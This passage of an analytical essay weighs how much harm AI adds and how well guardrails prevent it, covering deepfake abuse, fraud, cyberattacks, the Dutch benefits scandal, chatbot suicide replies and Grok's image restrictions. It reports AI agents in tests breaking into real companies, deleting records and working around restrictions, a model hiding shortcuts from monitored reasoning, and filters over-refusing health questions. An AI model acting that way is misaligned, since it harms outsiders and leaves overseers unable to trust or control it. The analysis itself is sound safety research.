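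In the United States, companies and the public report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The breakdown for 2025 does not support reading these figures as evidence of an explosion.

| Subject of the reports | Reports in 2025 |
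|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services, with no information investigators could act on | 1.1 million |
| Using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but its role is unclear | over 133,000 |
| Trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material in AI training data | over 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
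| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how Amazon's reports of suspected child sexual abuse images misled the public. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data and reporting anything that resembled known abuse images. The reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked 380,000 times in the first half of 2025. *The New York Times* reported that AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the internet", and the press release for a US Senate bill cited the article. Months later, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to produce many false matches, so some reports may not have involved abuse material at all.

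Even without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, but the listed categories add up to only about 330,000. Reports in which the use of AI is unclear may account for part of the gap. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* puts their number at more than 200,000.

NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted the reports had labelled only about 11,000. The CyberTipline received 61.8 million files in 2025 alone, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, so AI-generated files were well under 1% of those reported. NCMEC also identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

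Surveys find far more victims than hotlines do. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates from a study in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, up from 397 in all of 2025. Children made these reports to Report Remove, a British service that helps them get sexual images of themselves taken down. Some reports involved ordinary photo editing, and not all the images were illegal. But children can report a fake only if they know it exists, find the service and feel able to use it, so the reports must miss most cases.

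Adults are also victims of image abuse. In a UN Women survey of more than 640 women in public-facing roles, 6% had been subjected to deepfakes or manipulated images, including non-sexual ones, according to Euronews' *Virtual rape, AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* (2026). An older form of abuse was more common, with 12% reporting that someone had shared personal images of them without consent.

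AI contributes to this crime mainly by removing the need for skill or an intimate picture. A convincing fake once took hours of editing, but a "nudify" app needs only an ordinary clothed photograph. Mainstream products can do the same when their filters are weak, as xAI's Grok did in early 2026. People who would never have learned to edit photographs, including the victim's classmates, can now make these images. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who treat the abuse as a joke are probably easier to deter with a filter than committed offenders.

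AI has also changed how offenders blackmail children. If a child refused to send a stranger a nude picture, the stranger used to have nothing to threaten them with. NCMEC has seen cases in which the child refused and the offender used AI to generate a fake instead. These children did what safety campaigns recommend and still became victims, which would have been much less likely without AI.

The case is harder to make for images of children who do not exist, which some people argue have no victim. But offenders also use AI to alter photographs of real victims, and investigators may spend time searching for an invented child instead of a real one. According to EconoTimes, the child-safety institute Childlight recommends counting fully synthetic images separately from altered pictures of identifiable children. Separate counts would make the added harm much easier to estimate.

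### Fraud and voice cloning

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. These made up about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints it received that year and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

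iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. Victims of these scams often lose large sums with or without AI, so we can't conclude that AI doubles what a criminal can steal. All investment scams together cost victims $8.6 billion. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

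SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". This is probably right for losses in which criminals used AI, because many victims never report a fraud, and people who send money to a cloned voice may never find out that it was cloned. But the losses that AI caused could be lower than $893 million. If half of these victims would have believed a scam call made without AI, AI added only about $447 million to the reported losses. The FBI first reported AI separately for 2025, so there is no earlier figure to show a trend.

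Evidence on what AI adds to fraud is better for voice cloning than for most other methods. In the old version of the family-emergency scam, the caller sobbed and hoped the grandparent would supply a name. The caller can now copy a real grandchild's voice from a recording. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners who heard a real recording and a clone judged the two voices to be the same person about 80% of the time. A frightened grandparent on a poor phone line would probably be no better at telling them apart.

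The experiment does not show how many more people pay. To measure that, police would have to ask every victim of a family-emergency scam whether the caller sounded like a particular person, then compare the success rates of the two kinds of call. Calculating those rates would also require data on people who hung up, and they rarely file complaints. AI clearly makes the deception more convincing, but nobody has measured its effect on total losses.

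### Cyberattacks

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that criminals can buy ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. Bengio and colleagues could not determine whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, because defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. Security researchers did this with two critical flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026.

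*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one of the best-documented cases of misuse, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions.

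A state-backed group already employs skilled attackers, so it could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. The model mainly saved labour. A team that needs a tenth of the staff for each attack can try many more targets, including small hospitals and town councils that were not previously worth its time. AI could let an unskilled criminal succeed in an attack that would otherwise fail, which would add more risk per attacker.

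Official statistics provide little evidence about either effect. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The count does not separate out attacks that used AI, and a victim usually cannot tell from the damage whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. AI companies can see misuse on their own services, but not what attackers do with open-weight models running on the attackers' machines. The FBI's AI figures don't help much because they consist mostly of investment scams.

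The evidence therefore shows that attackers use AI and that it saves them work, but not how much more damage they do as a result. Of these three kinds of misuse, sexual images provide the strongest case that AI has added serious harm, because victims can often point to a fake that the offender had no other practical way to make.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A public authority can harm people with an automated system while trying to enforce the law. In the Netherlands, parents can claim much of the cost of childcare from the government, which pays in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to help decide whom to check.

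*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications which features tended to go with errors. One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model then gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. The officials were not told why a score was high, so they began with a suspicion they could not test.

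The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority did not need nationality to assess risk, because a parent's right to the benefit depended on lawful residence, which officials could check directly. In 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Selection for a check harmed parents mainly because the checks were unfair. Officials often stopped payments during the investigation and demanded years of paperwork. If they found a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, they could reclaim the entire benefit for the year. A parent who received €9,000 but failed to pay €200 of their own share might have to return all €9,000. Officials also labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, and so denied them a reasonable repayment plan. Some parents lost their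 homes or jobs.

Almost 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. That figure includes parents whom officials had investigated for other reasons, such as using a childminding agency they suspected of fraud, so it is not a count of families harmed by the algorithm. In one such investigation, which began in 2013, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families at once.

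Other harms are even harder to attribute to the scandal. Child protection services took more than 1,000 children of affected parents into care, but when Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022, it found no evidence that the scandal had made such measures more likely. The comparison may miss individual cases, but it is a reason not to blame the scandal for every misfortune its victims suffered.

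In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee criticised lawmakers for writing a law with no allowance for hardship, officials for assuming fraud, and administrative judges for upholding a harsh interpretation of the law for years. The highest administrative court abandoned that interpretation in October 2019, ruling that officials could reclaim a proportionate amount. The government resigned in January 2021.

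Some of the harm would have occurred without the model. Suppose officials can check 1,000 applications a month and 10% of applicants are not Dutch. Random checks would reach about 100 non-Dutch families, while a model that treats foreign nationality as a sign of risk might select 300. The same number of families are checked in both cases, so most of the total harm comes from what officials do afterwards. The model shifts 200 of the checks from Dutch families to non-Dutch ones.

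Adding up harm alone would show no net effect from that shift, since 200 families are worse off and 200 are better off. The shift is still wrong, because officials singled out the families left worse off for a characteristic that had no bearing on their entitlement. In this case, the cost-benefit inequality needs a separate rule against discrimination.

The model may also have added to the damage. If it was better than chance at detecting small mistakes, more families were ruined over them than if officials had chosen cases at random. A high score may also have made officials more suspicious, although nobody has measured this. But the law and the officials' conduct explain most of the damage, and the scandal would have been much smaller if the tax authority had asked parents only for the money they owed.

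Guardrails on the model alone would therefore have prevented only part of the harm. Excluding nationality would have made the selection fairer, and telling officials and parents the reasons for a high score would have made errors easier to challenge. Neither change would have stopped a small mistake from leaving a family with an enormous debt. Automated decisions need limits on their consequences as well as on the software, such as a rule that a person must examine the evidence before anyone loses a payment because of a score.

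### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched records of about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests and found three more incidents, which it published on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January. In each incident, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information in what its instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but the simulation was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

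Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September.

| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It did not stop on its own |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It continued although it recognised that the company was real |
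| Internal research model | It entered accounts belonging to organisations unrelated to the test | It stopped once it concluded that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Investigation continuing |

The three incidents disclosed in July involved six test runs, or about one in every 23,500 searched. The rate may have been much higher among runs with a working internet connection, because most of the runs searched were presumably isolated from the internet as intended.

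Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. At first it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. It later concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In one experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

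This is Anthropic's account of its own failure, and the company has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Outsiders were less inclined to treat the incidents as something new. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls them failures of containment, which decades-old security practices address. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* goes further and asks whether the disclosure was partly marketing. It points out that none of the break-ins would have happened without prompting, which is true, but the companies that were broken into had not done the prompting.

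Other developers had similar accidents. In August 2026, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during testing. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies.

The next disclosure concerned more ordinary tasks. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

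In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little police time. *The Business Times* reported that the police were angrier about the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident.

### Ordinary reasons to isolate agents

None of these incidents killed anyone, and explaining why they were wrong doesn't require a theory about rogue AI. One outside company had its users' data copied and some of its records deleted without permission, and others had to check their systems after installing a malicious package. A false tip about a murder can take detectives away from a real lead or send them to an innocent person's door. If a human contractor had done these things by mistake, the harm would be enough to justify stricter supervision, even with no risk of extinction.

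The share of harm attributable to AI is also much easier to establish here than it was for suicide or psychosis. The deleted records would still exist if the agent had not run. Investigators can read a log of what it did, and there is no hidden illness or human criminal that might explain the loss instead.

Isolating the cybersecurity tests would also have taken very little effort. The tests, which an outside partner had built, were meant to run without internet access, so proper isolation would have taken nothing away from them, and the only extra work was checking that the connection was closed. Under Learned Hand's test, a developer who skips such an easy check is negligent even if the probability of a break-in is low. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A closed connection would have protected outsiders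 whether a model sincerely mistook the internet for a simulation or ignored the evidence that it was real.

An agent that needs the internet for its work requires permissions instead, such as having to ask a person before spending money or submitting anything to the police or another public body. Detection also matters, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test or use an unexpected internet connection, ends the task and alerts a person. Requiring developers to promptly notify anyone their agents have affected would address the Philadelphia police's complaint without restricting what agents can do.

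Such incidents are stronger evidence for strict testing rules than for broad limits on agents the public uses. In the cybersecurity tests, the models were following instructions to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. The October cases are better evidence about everyday work because some arose in internal use, but Anthropic found little damage there.

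Regulators have begun to act on these ordinary grounds. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. *The Next Web* reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which agents broke into other companies' systems. If they are right, the victims would have to rely on ordinary computer-crime and negligence law.

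## How much harm guardrails prevent

A guardrail may not prevent a harm even when there is strong evidence that AI causes it. In the cost-benefit inequality, e is the fraction of the attributable harm that a guardrail prevents. In the invented example of a crisis-response feature, e was 0.2. Companies and researchers rarely measure e, because they would have to estimate how many people would have come to harm without the guardrail. They usually measure how a system responds or how people use it.

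For a chatbot's crisis feature, better outputs would mean fewer dangerous answers to users who mention suicide, less harmful use would mean fewer users asking for help with a suicide attempt, and fewer people harmed would mean fewer attempts and deaths. Improving one measure may not improve the next, because a user who gets a better answer may never have been in danger, and one who stops asking may have gone to another chatbot.

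The share of attempts a guardrail blocks can be much larger than the share of harm it prevents. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attempts to make sexual deepfakes on one service, and half of the blocked users make the same image with another tool. The company could truthfully report a 90% fall on its service, but the total number of images would fall by only 45%.

### Better answers from chatbots

In October 2025 OpenAI reported on an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, meant to improve its replies to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, advising on goals or rating replies. OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

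| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Share of replies passing automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns show comparisons with the previous version of GPT-5, so the percentages can't be ranked against each other. The clinicians' ratings are the most independent of the three, although the raters belonged to a network that OpenAI had built. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, and pairs of them agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. In the real-use figures, an undesired reply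 is one that departs from OpenAI's own guidelines. A model trained to follow those guidelines should score better, whether or not they are good for users.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update to address danger that builds up gradually. The update uses "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. In internal tests, safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. But the tests cover a real weakness, since many of the worst reported cases involved weeks of conversation.

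Outside researchers have used a standard set of questions instead. Ryan McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions related to suicide, and 13 clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. The researchers then put every question to each of three chatbots 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) report in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* that all three chatbots declined the riskiest questions, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. Between those extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish low-risk questions from high-risk ones.

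In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five newer models in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times through the consumer website and 100 times through the programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products. The API leaves out most or all of the filters and hidden instructions used on the consumer site, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what product-level safeguards add to the model's own training.

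For the six questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, 24.8% of API replies were direct answers, compared with 4.6% on the consumer sites. The consumer rate is about 80% lower, but the gap varies enormously between companies.

| Model | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers on the consumer site |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48% | 0% |
| Grok | 43% | 3% |
| Llama | 17% | 0.2% |
| Gemini | 16% | 14% |
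| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 6% |

Claude and Grok gave almost three-quarters of the direct answers through the API, but their consumer sites blocked nearly all of these answers. ChatGPT answered these six questions directly more often on its consumer site than through the API. Gemini did the same across the full set of 30, with 76.7% direct answers on its site and 71.0% through the API. Safeguards may not explain all of these differences, since consumer sites can search the web and their owners can change them without notice.

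A direct answer is also only a rough sign of danger. When someone with suicidal thoughts asked for advice, Grok's consumer site never answered directly, but Cantor and colleagues point out that a direct answer with crisis resources would be appropriate there. The study tested only single messages, so it doesn't cover the long conversations in which safeguards have tended to weaken.

A product built on these models, such as a video game whose characters run on Claude or Grok, gets the API's behaviour unless its developer adds safeguards. A child might confide in such a character. A regulator who tested only the consumer sites would conclude that Claude never answers the most dangerous questions.

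### Grok's image restrictions as a natural experiment

The best evidence on harmful use comes from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Users can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly in the same thread. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, who owns both companies, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Requests to undress women in photographs then rose sharply, and X restricted the feature in two steps about a week apart. Because the restrictions came suddenly, researchers could compare what Grok posted before and after them.

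Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with it. Their analysis for *The New York Times* conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced just over 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

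Neither figure counts victims. The Center counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, and Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that many visible requests came from adult performers promoting themselves with their own pictures. But even if half of the 1.8 million images were harmless, Grok would have posted about 100,000 abusive ones a day.

On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that it had also blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, has the only comparable figures from before and after. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that 53% of Grok's images in a sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that the share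 was below 10% by 13–14 January. The share therefore fell by more than 80%, and the number of revealing images must have fallen further, because Grok was also posting fewer images.

It is unclear how much of the fall the restrictions caused, because there was no version of X without them for comparison. The craze might have faded anyway, as Indicator had predicted, and companies tend to add guardrails at the height of a scandal, when use is likely to fall whatever they do. The timing is also puzzling, because AI Forensics took its second sample before or just as X announced the block on revealing clothing. A paywall reduces the number of images but need not change what share of them is sexual. X may have introduced the block before announcing it, or people making bikini pictures as a joke may have been the least willing to pay. Even so, a drop this large within two weeks is hard to attribute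 to boredom alone.

The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. In about 3% of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse, a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced it. This figure is not comparable with AI Forensics' 53%, because AI Forensics counted every image of a lightly dressed person, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. They also have no data from before the restrictions, so they cannot measure how much abuse changed.

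Their data suggest a simple additional guardrail, which is to suspend an account after its first confirmed case. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, 170 had made more than one such request, and these repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases. Suspensions could have prevented up to 45% of all the cases, provided that X detected each case quickly and the users didn't open new accounts. A paywall makes opening new accounts harder, since each one needs new payment details.

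### Whether users moved to other tools

Some of the abuse moved to xAI's own website and app, where the restrictions on X did not apply, so the company itself provided the substitute for the service it had restricted. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, describes an AI Forensics analysis of 2,000 user conversations from 19 January, most of which depicted nudity or sexual activity. Many may have involved invented adults, but the researchers found that people could still make sexualised images of real individuals there. Months later, WIRED found dozens of highly sexualised creations on public Grok links, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

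Users could also leave xAI altogether. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into nude images, some for as little as $1. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. These sites could easily absorb frustrated Grok users, but the study covers only December 2025 to March 2026 and did not test whether traffic rose after X's restrictions.

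More determined users run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can filter anything. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request and make sexual deepfakes, and identified 24,105 images and videos over 41 days in early 2026. One open-weight model accounted for two-thirds of the videos, and one family of open-weight models for 42% of the fully synthetic images. A filter on Grok or ChatGPT would not affect these. Deleting the specialised models that users share would not do much either, since 63% of those on the main archive had already disappeared from their original host at least once and people could still download them.

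The 4chan board produced about 590 items a day, while Grok at its peak posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The 4chan material was more explicit, and the board is only one of many places to obtain it. Still, the difference suggests that most people who used Grok this way were not already committed to making deepfakes and did it because the feature was easily available. Many would probably not have searched for a specialist site if the feature had been removed.

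Committed users are harder to deter. In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the effects on three other sites. To estimate how each site's deepfake section would have developed without the two events, they combined other pornographic sections into a "synthetic control", weighted to match the deepfake section's past activity.

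Activity exceeded the prediction on all three sites, by an average of 737 posts a week on the first, 103 in the AI category of the second and 3,294 on 4chan's request board. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity elsewhere without reducing it. The claim that they moved activity is less secure than the claim that they did not reduce it. AI image tools were improving at the time, which would have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography used for comparison. On the first site, the increase began in March, before either event. The study does show that the threat of prosecution did not reduce deepfake activity on these sites within five months.

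A guardrail can still reduce harm when blocked users switch to other tools, if they do less damage with those tools. To make and spread a deepfake, an abuser used to need a specialist tool, a copy of the photograph, and somewhere to post the result. Grok combined all three and put the image under the victim's post, where her friends and colleagues could see it. An abuser who moves to a private app still violates her privacy, but if the image never leaves his computer, it can't humiliate her in public. X's restrictions could therefore have prevented considerable harm even if every blocked user had made the same picture elsewhere.

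### Removing a dangerous ability

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because users can remove a filter but cannot easily teach the model what it never learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test. Its new model would score 90%, but leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data lowers that to 80%.

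The removal makes the model fail twice as many of the tasks, but it cancels only 10 of the 60 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. A removal could fall short like this because finding a flaw in a program takes some of the same skills as writing and repairing programs. Developers want their models to have those skills, which are much harder to leave out than descriptions of attacks.

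The test score doesn't measure how many attacks the change prevents. Suppose a criminal makes independent attempts on three targets, each as hard as the average test task. The chance of breaking into at least one would fall from 99.9% to 99.2%. The change would matter more if the model now fails at tasks that serious attacks depend on, such as moving undetected through a hospital's network. A skilled group could train the model on the missing material, though an unskilled criminal probably couldn't.

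The guarded model is much more dangerous than the old model, but slightly less dangerous than the same model without the guardrail. The comparison with the unguarded version is the right one for judging the guardrail, while the comparison with the old model matters for deciding whether to publish the weights.

### When the evidence disappears and the harm doesn't

Some guardrails suppress the signs that would help people notice a problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. If a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model would probably mention shortcuts less often. That would look like success, but the model might still be taking them.

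The penalty depends on what the model writes, so the model can avoid it by writing less about its shortcuts. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning would then overestimate the improvement and lose a useful way to find the remaining shortcuts.

The same thing can happen with users. If a company blocks certain words and counts how often they appear, the count will fall once people phrase their requests differently. CIR's *Grok'd* found that more than half of the abusive requests to Grok in an hour on 7 January used similar or repeated wording, so a simple filter could have stopped a lot of casual abuse. But Fontana and colleagues found that after the restrictions, many abusive requests were for small changes to clothing or pose, each of which could look innocent without the photograph. A word filter would miss these requests, and they would not appear in its statistics.

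The best protection is to measure success by something the guardrail doesn't act on. AI Forensics did this by examining the images Grok posted, regardless of what users had typed. Repeated tests also help if they are large enough. Reuters reporters asked Grok to put people in sexual or humiliating poses, and it complied with 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could be chance, and Reuters could not determine the cause.

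### Evidence of fewer people harmed

For suicide and psychosis, the evidence covers only chatbots' replies. OpenAI counted better replies, and McBain's and Cantor's teams counted direct answers, but none of them tracked whether users recovered, attempted suicide or were hospitalized. The review by Elbarbary and colleagues covers eleven studies of chatbots and suicide, but the few with results from real people didn't test guardrails. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, but the survey had no comparison group, and the result concerns the chatbot, not a guardrail on it. A pilot trial in emergency departments found that a purpose-built clinical chatbot improved the care patients received, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether it prevented suicides.

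Making replies safer could reduce deaths a lot or hardly at all. If dangerous replies cause the harm and each is equally likely to do so, a 65% fall in dangerous replies would prevent about 65% of the harm (e ≈ 0.65). If the harm comes mainly from months of flattery in which no single reply looks dangerous, e could be close to zero. A randomised rollout that tracked hospital admissions could distinguish the two cases.

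Sexual images are different because publishing the image is itself the injury. Whenever Grok did not post an abusive picture under a woman's photograph, she was spared that humiliation, so a fall in public images is close to a fall in harm. X's restrictions are therefore the guardrail with the best evidence of protecting people, although nobody counted the victims before and after and some of the fall would have happened anyway. The restrictions did less for people already harmed. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

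A hacking test measures only what a model can do, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer break-ins. There is a stronger case that isolating AI agents during tests prevents harm, because an agent without an internet connection can't reach outsiders' systems. However, that case is based on how isolation works, not on a count of incidents before and after it was introduced.

A guardrail that costs little can be worth having even when e is unknown. The break-even method works for e as well as for the attributable share. In the invented example, the crisis feature cost $70 million a year on a service whose users suffered 10,000 suicides. If the chatbot caused 1% of those deaths, or 100, the feature would have to prevent seven of them to break even, so e would need to be at least 7%. If the chatbot caused 5%, an e of 1.4% would be enough. If it caused only 0.1%, e would need to be at least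 70%, and the evidence on outputs doesn't show that any safeguard is that effective.

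## What guardrails cost

Critics argue that guardrails cost more than they seem to because many of the costs go unrecorded. A family may sue over a death linked to a chatbot, but a cancer patient who gets a poor answer because of a guardrail usually closes the chat without reporting it. Such losses belong in C, the total yearly cost in the cost-benefit inequality, and can be large in total across a billion users. C also includes lost privacy, the work of complying with laws, the benefits people miss while a product is delayed, and the power a government gains over what people can say and read.

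### Refusing legitimate requests

Over-refusal varies so much between models and subjects that no single rate describes it. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages and counted only refusals that gave the user no useful information. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, with none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu.

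Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how much a broad filter can block. It came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and send suspicious ones to a weaker model. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 500 ordinary health questions, entered during the model's first four days. The system sent 243 (48.6%) to the weaker model, including 88.9% of those about cancer and 79.3% of those about reproductive health. The word "survive" triggered the filter 95% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of those 243 questions.

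A patient whose question went to the weaker model would normally still get an answer, so the loss was much smaller than with a flat refusal. Anthropic accepted that loss knowingly. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. If that reduction applied evenly to the 500 health questions, the filter would still catch about 36 of them, or 7%.

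Most of the burden on patients was therefore temporary. But professional biologists and drug developers were still blocked, and delaying a treatment can also lead to deaths. The filter was meant to prevent a severe misuse of AI, making biological weapons. Someone who thinks AI adds little to that danger would see almost no benefit to offset these harms.

More refusals don't necessarily mean more protection. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 141 prompts in sets of three. Each set described the same protein-design task, but the target was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from a toxin or an organism under strict controls. A well-aimed safeguard should refuse the riskiest version much more often than the harmless one. Grok 4.20 had the widest gap between those two refusal rates, at 79 percentage points, although six other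 models refused more prompts overall.

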